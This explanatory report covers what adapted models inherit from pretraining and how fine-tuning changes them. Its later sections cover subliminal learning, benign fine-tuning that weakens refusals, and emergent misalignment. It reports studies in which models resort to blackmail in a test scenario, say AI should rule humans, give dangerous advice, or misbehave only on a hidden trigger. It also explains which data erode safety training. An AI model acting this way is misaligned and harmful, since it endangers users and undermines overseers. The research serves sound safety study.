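In the earlier example with two tasks and one weight, MAML's best starting point is 64.5, which leads to losses of 227 and 135 after five steps. The worst-case objective moves the starting point to 58.6, where both losses after five steps are 184. The higher loss falls by 19%, but the other rises by 36%, and the total rises from 362 to 368.

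If no training task has an error above 10%, no change in how often those tasks occur can push the average above 10%. Training to keep the worst task's error low has drawbacks besides a worse average. A task with random labels has a high loss whatever the model does, so it can dominate training at the expense of tasks that could improve. The developer also needs enough data to estimate each task's error separately. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 examples spread evenly over 100 tasks are enough to estimate the average error to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating all 100 task errors to within 5 points, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that close, takes about 1,660 examples of each task, or 166,000 in total.

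A compromise is to minimise the average loss over the worst few per cent of tasks, which makes training less sensitive to a single bad task than minimising the loss on the worst task alone. But neither objective protects against kinds of task that are missing from training. If one task in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind.

### What each approach assumes

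All of these guarantees cover only what the loss measures. A hospital could have an excellent bound on a language model's diagnostic errors and still have none on how often the model reveals a patient's records, unless the loss and the data included that behaviour. The table compares the standard form of each approach.

| | Training from scratch | Transfer learning | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
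| What the developer samples | Labelled examples of one task | Source examples, then usually a smaller set of target examples | Tasks, then examples of each task |
| What training minimises | Average loss on the training examples | Average loss on the source, then on the target examples | Average loss across tasks after adapting to each one |
| What the guarantee assumes | Future examples come from the same distribution | Without target labels, the divergence and λ are small; after fine-tuning, future examples resemble the target examples | New tasks come from the same distribution of tasks |
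| What stays unverified | Whether the distribution has changed since training | λ, if there are no target labels; after fine-tuning, behaviour outside the target examples | Errors on rare tasks and on kinds of task missing from training |

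## What an adapted model inherits from its pretraining

A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded network chooses the X-rays it trains on, but it usually knows little about what the network learned before. Fine-tuning corrects that earlier learning only where it affects the loss on the hospital's own X-rays. Other things the network learned can stay in the weights and affect its output when it is given a different kind of X-ray.

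### What a small dataset leaves alone

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier, which has one weight for each input value. For a training example x with label y, the slope of the loss is

(p − y)·x,

where p is the predicted probability. Every step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training examples. With 500 films of 50,176 pixels each, all the steps together can change the weights in at most 500 independent directions. The other 49,676 stay exactly as pretraining left them, however long the training lasts.

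Suppose most pretraining films with a marker printed in the corner showed pneumonia, so the classifier gives the marker a weight of 3. None of the hospital's films has the marker, so its value is always 0 and training on them leaves its weight at 3. If the hospital later buys a machine that prints the marker, the marker adds 3 to every film's score, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by e³, or about 20. A film that would have had a 10% probability of pneumonia now gets 69%.

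In a deep network, different images share the same weights, so fine-tuning also changes the features of unfamiliar images, as Kumar and colleagues found. But the loss doesn't direct those changes towards removing an unwanted association, so only experiments can show whether the association disappears.

### Biases that survive transfer

Salman and colleagues began by creating an artificial bias, adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They pretrained a network on the altered dataset and adapted it to ordinary datasets without squares. They then put the square on test images and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. A network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet served as the control, since the square can cause a few errors in any network.

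When they retrained only the last layer, the square caused more errors than in the control across a range of target datasets. Training the whole network weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a further test on one dataset, other network designs were less affected by the bias under full fine-tuning. Altering a small share of the photographs was enough to make the bias transfer, and altering more did not strengthen it.

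Natural biases transferred too. In one experiment, the network classified faces as old or young. The skewed source data held 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women, and the control data held 2,500 of each. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned both networks on a balanced set, again with 2,500 of each. The network from the skewed source still relied more on gender to judge age than the control network did, whether they had trained only the last layer or every layer. In another experiment, people appeared with dogs but not with cats in the source photographs. After fine-tuning on 485 dogs and 485 cats, all pictured without people, the network's answers still depended heavily on whether a person was in the picture.

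Both experiments exaggerated a bias to measure it. Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that ImageNet already contains, and found that a pattern of crossed wires makes a network trained on ImageNet more likely to predict "chain-link fence". They laid this pattern over test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, none of them fences. This highly skewed the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were not affected, so the sensitivity must have come from pretraining.

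The evidence on repairing such biases is mixed. Spreading yellow squares evenly over the target classes removed the planted bias when the whole network was fine-tuned, but not when only the last layer was. Balancing the faces by gender did not remove the age bias in either case. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, confirm that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but find that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with little loss of performance. To make such a correction, developers must know which bias to look for, and downloaded networks rarely come with a list of their biases. Behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a pretrained model can also survive adaptation.

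### When many products share one base

Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from the same weights tend to make similar mistakes. This matters most when one product is supposed to catch another's errors. Suppose two products check every chest X-ray, and each misses 5% of pneumonia cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same case only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If they inherited the same weakness and always miss the same cases, that figure is 5%, and the second product catches none of the first's misses.

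Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues extended it to pretrained models in 2022. They argued that a shared base model spreads its biases to every application built on it, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises. They also introduced a measure of how consistently separate systems exclude the same people. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), their results support the hypothesis that shared components make this exclusion worse.

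Switching to another supplier helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are large or come from the same company. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement is too much depends on what one expects independent models to do, and on which models and questions one compares. Suppose two models always answer 80 easy questions correctly and guess independently on 20 hard ones, with a 50% chance of being right each time. On average, each is wrong on 10% of all the questions, and both are wrong on 5%. That is more than the 1% predicted by multiplying their error rates, but only because some questions are harder than others.

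*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which mostly discusses hiring, presents the main counter-argument. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out either way. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes depend on one ranking instead of on how many rankings interact.

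The first point does not carry over to medicine. Hedden and Raghavan accept that different algorithms would help more people if everyone above a fixed score got a job, and diagnosis is more like that case, because one patient's missed pneumonia doesn't free up a correct diagnosis for someone else. The second point does carry over, because ten developers who build on one base can pool their testing, while ten who train separate networks must each test their own. One well-tested base could therefore be safer than ten untested ones. However, tests of the base do not cover what each developer's fine-tuning changes, and repairing the base does not repair the copies already in use.

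Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection stronger: a single algorithm loses the benefit of pooling several independent judgements. Combining many algorithms into one system could restore that benefit, but they are unsure whether this is feasible.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also inherit traits from another model's output. Developers often train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, a practice called distillation, and may filter out undesirable answers first. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that traits can pass through such filters, and called the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the basic design in four steps.

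1. Give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. Fine-tune the student on those sequences, without showing it the instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados* reports that in the original experiments with GPT-4.1, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. Students of misaligned teachers encouraged crime and violence, even after Cloud and colleagues filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

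Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Let both models start from weights θ, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change Δ. Write g for the slope of the model's output with respect to its weights, on some unrelated input. The teacher's output there differs from the student's by about g·Δ. One gradient step towards the teacher's output then changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of

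(g·Δ)g.

The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher. It equals (g·Δ)², which cannot be negative. For example, if Δ = (3, −1) and g = (1, 1), then g·Δ = 2 and the student moves in the direction (2, 2). Its second weight increases while the teacher's decreased, but the overall movement is still towards the teacher, since 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4 is positive. The argument holds for small changes and does not show that the student will acquire the whole trait. It also assumes that g is the same for both models, which is no longer true if they start from different weights.

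### How much a shared start matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared start is necessary. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small language models with versions that differ in starting weights and in the order of training data. They counted the runs in which a student had a higher probability of naming the teacher's animal than any control student did, then measured how far that probability exceeded the matched control's.

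| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't required. Transfer also worked between models of different sizes and designs. It depended less on a shared starting point in another form of distillation, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million weights and tested harmless preferences. The strongest results between different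 Pythia models often came after training had damaged the student's general language ability.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments with larger models, it was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained at rank 32 with the standard opening instruction for the language model Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that instruction, but in only 12.9% when tested without any, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer under full fine-tuning, though only in a small Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

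Researchers disagree about what carries the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the teacher's. Training on these preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia model family, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector.

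Other follow-ups show how a simple test could miss the problem. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so asking only about the original trait isn't enough. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on one another's output and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a possible check that reads acquired traits from the student's LoRA weights without the training data.

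### Traits that survive filtering in a commercial model

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal report by a Google DeepMind team, attributes most of the safety-relevant traits of the company's Gemini language model to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that this may not hold for other models.

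The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, studied two of these traits: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's training set. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the same prompts were paired with the other developer's original answers.

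Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to only these prompts removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team suggests that when the clearest examples are missing, the student still learns the confusion from related behaviour in the remaining ones. Developers may therefore do better to replace bad answers than to delete them.

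The team counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning because the teacher and student had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results seem to weaken that inference. But the training answers had some connection to the traits, and mild examples could have escaped the filter, so the cause remains open.

### Whether good properties last

If unwanted traits can survive adaptation, a developer might try to build in good ones during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI systems. One was trained on ordinary web text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. For one model, these documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and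 for the other, they showed them behaving badly. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Scenarios from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
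| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, some of them about safety. With an added instruction to behave well, the model that had seen good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well.

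The bad examples had no such lasting effect. After further training, the model that had seen them made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

The models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world, and each model came from a single training run. The safety examples in the further training mostly concerned misuse, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking, so better-matched training might have narrowed the gap. The good examples also lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 points, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

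Filtering may be more useful for removing knowledge than for shaping behaviour. Tice and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who kept models from learning chosen technical topics by strictly filtering the pretraining data. They also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. This tendency would help good traits from pretraining last, but it would also make safety training easier to undo.

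## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a language model comply with more harmful requests. A hospital might fine-tune a chat model on ordinary patient questions and later find that the model answers requests it used to refuse. The training loss does not show this change, just as it does not show when a model forgets other skills. People can also remove safeguards on purpose, but accidental weakening is easier to overlook.

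### The first demonstration

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and trained for a single pass through the data. They also joined Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about pictures. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share with the worst rating.

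| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 with image encoder | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning consistently increased the models' likelihood of answering requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than requests of other kinds, so a safety test with few questions on these subjects would underestimate the loss of safety.

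### Newer models and other kinds of data

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with narrower tasks. They fine-tuned three models on school mathematics problems or on SQL, a language for querying databases. The table shows how often each model then complied with malicious instructions from HEx-PHI, the benchmark developed from the 2023 study.

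| Model | Before | Maths, 5 epochs | Maths, 20 epochs | SQL, 5 epochs | SQL, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

The amount of training may explain much of why SQL looks more damaging than mathematics. The SQL training set was about ten times larger, so five epochs of SQL covered more than twice as many examples as 20 epochs of mathematics. The rates also vary between studies. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) used the same mathematics problems and benchmark with a different automated judge. Its rate for Llama-3.1-8B was similar (12.3%), but its rate for Qwen2.5-7B was less than half as high (14.3%).

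Harmless fine-tuning also weakens safety training in models that take speech as input. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models on random portions of a set of harmless spoken questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of complying with harmful spoken requests rose from 0.2% to between 5% and 12%, and Audio Flamingo 3's rose from 7.7% to between 14% and 25%. Kimi-Audio's rate started at 4.6% and hardly changed after training on a quarter or half of the data, but reached 32.7% with three quarters. For models that take images, Roh and colleagues cite later work that attributes the weakness to the instruction training itself, which biases the model towards complying.

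None of these experiments used a medical or legal dataset. A hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own data has good reason to expect some loss of safety, but it can't use these results to estimate how much.

### Recognising harm without refusing

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3-8B still recognises harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. The paper measured the model's internal activity along two directions, each found by averaging the activity over two kinds of text and subtracting one average from the other. One direction came from harmless and harmful prompts, and the other from compliant and refusing answers. After fine-tuning, the model's activity still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but harmful prompts now pushed it much further towards compliance.

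Roh and colleagues found a similar split in Audio Flamingo 3, where the signal for refusal collapsed in the later layers. Their evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker because they had to estimate its refusal direction from a single request that the original model had answered. They also argue that fine-tuning a text model destroys recognition along with refusal, but the *DataShield* result contradicts this for at least one text model.

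Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the loss of refusal. They are compatible with one another, but they predict different things.

| Proposed cause | Harmless data that should do most damage | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training acts mainly on the first words of an answer | Data that change how answers begin | Keeping the first words close to the original model's |
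| Weights slide back towards pretraining | Almost any data, given enough training | Much more safety training |
| The task and safety losses have opposing slopes | Data whose slope opposes the safety slope | Removing the opposing part of each step |
| Some harmless examples resemble harmful ones internally | The examples with the closest resemblance | Leaving those examples out |

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

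A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Once a model has written those words, it completes the refusal as an ordinary continuation, so safety training can succeed while changing little beyond the opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) developed this explanation by comparing safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models with their pretrained versions. Fine-tuning on helpful answers teaches a model to start answering immediately, which would overwrite what safety training had changed.

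The same paper proposes a training loss that protects the opening. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the log-probability of each token in the training answer with a constant weight of 1. The new loss changes that weight to

2 / (1 + r^β),

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets how strict the limit is. Suppose fine-tuning has doubled a token's probability, so r = 2. With β = 2, the weight falls to 2/5 = 0.4, and with β = 0.1 it stays at 0.97. A developer can therefore use a high β for the first few tokens and a low one for the rest. (These values of β are only for illustration.)

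Goel and colleagues tried this limit during the mathematics training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it cut harmful compliance from 12.3% to 3.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 14.3% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, compliance rose from 14% to 20%. These results suggest the explanation is incomplete, since the limit should otherwise work in every model. The first words seem to matter a great deal in the Llama models and much less in the Qwen models.

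Two other results suggest that refusal need not be shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, although it shows clearly only when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order and pacing of safety training and measured how strongly the trained model suppressed unsafe text. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Deeper safety training is possible, but this measurement does not show whether it would survive later fine-tuning on harmless data.

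### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji and colleagues found that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, which suggests a second explanation. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so almost any further training might return the model to its pretrained behaviour.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, provide a partial test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset and tracked how far its weights moved in two directions. The "danger" direction is where training on unsafe answers moves the weights, and the "safety" direction is where additional safety training moves them. The harmless fine-tuning moved the weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The pattern held for three models and two datasets.

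If fine-tuning simply reversed safety training, the weights should have moved backwards along the safety direction. But that direction came from extra training of a finished model, so it may differ from the path the original safety training took. A result from Roh and colleagues also counts against the idea that fine-tuning generally pulls models back towards unsafe behaviour. When they fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 on written transcripts instead of recordings, its rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 7.7% to 2.1%.

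Qwen3-8B's safety score (higher is safer) fell only from about 5 to 4 while its weights covered most of the distance along the danger direction. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. Developers who check safety only early in training could therefore miss most of the decline.

### When the task and safety losses conflict

Zhang, Ma and colleagues directly compared the slope of the task loss, g, with the slope of the safety loss, s, scaled to length 1. A small step against g changes the safety loss in proportion to −g·s. If g·s is negative, each step that improves task performance also makes refusal worse.

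They found that the two sets of slopes often did point in conflicting directions. The safety slopes also lay in a small number of directions, and a single safety example was enough to estimate the main one. Their remedy, safety-preserving fine-tuning, removes the conflicting part of each step:

g′ = g − (g·s)s.

For example, if s = (0, 1) and g = (3, −1), then g·s = −1 and g′ = (3, 0). For a small step, progress on the task is proportional to g·g′ = 9, compared with 10 for the original step, so the new step makes a tenth less progress and leaves the safety loss unchanged. As the weights change, s can change too, so its estimate may need updating.

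Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that this recovers nearly all of the original safety while maintaining task performance, in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlation between slopes, because they changed the suspected cause and the effect largely disappeared. If the explanation is right, damage should also build up with more steps, as it did with mathematics and SQL. But Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily produce more harmful answers, possibly because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

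### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

The gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the safety loss may conflict because harmless and harmful requests share features. A fine-tuning step that makes the model more likely to answer "How do I kill a process on my computer?" could also make it more likely to answer a violent request that produces similar internal activity.

Roh and colleagues tested this by ranking harmless recordings by their resemblance to harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the quarter of recordings closest in meaning, Kimi-Audio complied with 87.1% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 5.4% after fine-tuning on a random quarter and 3.3% after fine-tuning on the quarter furthest in meaning. The effect was much smaller on a second benchmark, where the three figures were 26.3%, 12.8% and 6.4%.

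Models differ in which kind of resemblance between training data and harmful requests weakens their safety training. Training on recordings that sounded like the harmful requests raised compliance with those requests to 23.5% in Qwen2.5-Omni but lowered it to 2.9% in Audio Flamingo 3. One speech synthesiser produced all the harmful requests, so some of this effect may come from the recordings' resemblance to its voice.

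The evidence from text models is less consistent. Wang and colleagues tested two earlier methods that rank examples by internal resemblance. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that the first method rated riskiest led to 84.2% harmful compliance, compared with 1.1% for the 1,000 it rated safest. The second method got the order backwards, with 9.6% for its riskiest examples and 25.6% for its safest. On Llama-2, even the first method failed to separate risky examples from safe ones. Resemblance can matter, but neither method of measuring it worked on both models.

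### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples did not help, and all three rates were still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

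Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared four remedies of this general kind on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on SQL. With no remedy, the model complied with 45.0% of harmful requests. Plain mixing reduced this to 38.5%, and switching between task data and safety data every few steps reduced it to 32.4%. The best of the four also trained the model to start refusing partway through an answer, but compliance was still 25.0%. The developer also has to choose how much weight to give safety, and a weight that suited one task could work badly on another.

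Goel and colleagues propose adaptive regularisation, which adjusts that weight during training. For each batch of examples, the total loss is

(1 − β) × task loss + β × KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8s.

KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and s estimates the batch's risk on a scale from 0 to 1. At s = 0, 90% of the weight goes to the task, and at s = 1, 90% goes to staying close to the original. The estimate comes from either a simple classifier applied to the original model's internal activity or a second language model that judges the answers.

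Goel and colleagues measured the effect on task performance as well as on safety. Each pair in the table gives accuracy on school mathematics, then compliance with harmful requests.

| Model | Accuracy before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Limit on first words | Adaptive regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7% | 65.8% / 29.0% | 69.0% / 22.3% | 69.6% / 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 73.6% / 12.3% | 75.1% / 3.7% | 77.2% / 2.7% |
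| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6% | 62.8% / 10.7% | 65.0% / 1.3% | 65.5% / 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 74.1% / 14.3% | 79.3% / 12.7% | 78.5% / 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 66.6% / 14.0% | 72.9% / 20.0% | 70.2% / 13.3% |

Adaptive regularisation had the lowest harmful compliance in every model and better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. But in four of the five models, training on mathematics made the model worse at mathematics, whichever method was used. A developer would have done better not to fine-tune those four, so the comparison is little evidence of how much accuracy the method sacrifices when fine-tuning works. It also doesn't show that the adaptive part helped, because mathematics problems should get a risk estimate near 0, in which case β stays near 0.1 and the method amounts to a weak, fixed penalty.

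Training with the classifier took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning, and training with the second language model took about 18% longer. Memory use roughly doubled unless the developer stored the original model's outputs in advance. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) describes another method, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training to steer it away from unsafe updates. Each step takes longer, but the method remains competitive when every method gets the same training time.

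Developers can also screen the data before training. Wang and colleagues score each example in three steps.

1. Compute the change in weights that one training step on the example would cause, and scale it to length 1 in each part of the network.
2. Measure how far this change points along the danger direction and how far along the safety direction.
3. Subtract the second number from the first and add up the results over the network.

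They then split 5,000 Dolly examples into five equal groups, ordered from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each. The copies' harmful compliance rates were 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%, in that order. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for larger models in the same family. From the riskiest group to the safest, compliance fell from 55.1% to 7.1% in the model with 14 billion weights and from 28.9% to 2.0% in the one with 32 billion, so the evidence for this remedy extends beyond the smallest models.

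These experiments measured safety, but not how well a model trained on the safest examples does the developer's task. It could do much worse if the risky examples are the useful ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed *DataShield*, a filter that scores examples by how far they shift a model towards compliance. They found that open-ended questions with long answers were more likely to weaken safety. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' open-ended questions can't simply drop such examples.

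Filtering can also fail. When Roh and colleagues kept only the recordings least like harmful requests, Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance with such requests still rose in most tests. Starting each prompt with a written instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced compliance to near zero for all three audio models on one benchmark. This requires no retraining, but protects the model only while the instruction is in the prompt.

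### Whether better settings would prevent the loss

Some researchers think poor training settings cause much of the loss. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Roh and colleagues, take this approach in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Several of the experiments above partly support this view. Qi and colleagues found that larger steps and smaller batches generally did more damage. Wang and colleagues chose a larger step size for their risk-score experiments to make the loss easier to see. The falling mathematics scores in Goel and colleagues' study suggest that 20 epochs was a poor choice for those models.

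However, careful settings have not been enough to prevent the loss of refusal. Qi and colleagues saw it in Llama-2 after one epoch at the officially recommended step size and batch size. Wang and colleagues saw it at a tenth of the step size they used for the risk scores, though over ten epochs. The riskiest Dolly examples led to 79.8% harmful compliance and the safest to 4.7%, and settings can't explain the difference because both groups had the same size and settings. The settings seem to control how far the weights move, and the data largely determine whether that movement weakens refusal.

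It is less clear whether some loss is unavoidable. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how well a model can do on both safety and the new task, which depend partly on how similar the safety data is to the task data. Goel and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from training objectives that don't adapt to risk, but their models still lost some safety in most cases. A fair test of better training settings would compare models that reach the same score on the developer's task, because very small training steps preserve safety by leaving the model almost unchanged.

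## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour far outside its subject

A model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers even to innocent questions on subjects that its narrow fine-tuning did not cover, whereas a model with weakened refusals does harm mainly when someone asks for it.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect and first reported it in a 2025 preprint. They describe the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained only insecure code, with no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

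The fine-tuned models gave surprising answers when Betley and colleagues asked them about subjects outside their fine-tuning. In the published examples, the models told a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested a contract killing to someone fed up with a husband, and said that AI should rule over humans.

To measure the effect, they had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. On eight selected questions, GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning and gave them 20% of the time afterwards. The rate after fine-tuning was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the choice of questions matters a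 great deal. The eight questions were ones that had produced interesting answers, and on 48 questions fixed in advance the rate for GPT-4o was 6%.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause. Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and these complied without showing the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tests only refusals could approve a model that gives dangerous advice to ordinary users.

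When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, the misalignment rate rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word.

### What the security-course control shows

Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security course. Neither this model nor one trained on secure code became broadly misaligned in the same way.

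Both insecure datasets train a model to write the same flawed programs, so the flaws alone cannot explain the difference. The datasets differ in their requests, which change what an answer implies about its writer. Giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it is helpful, while giving it to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers.

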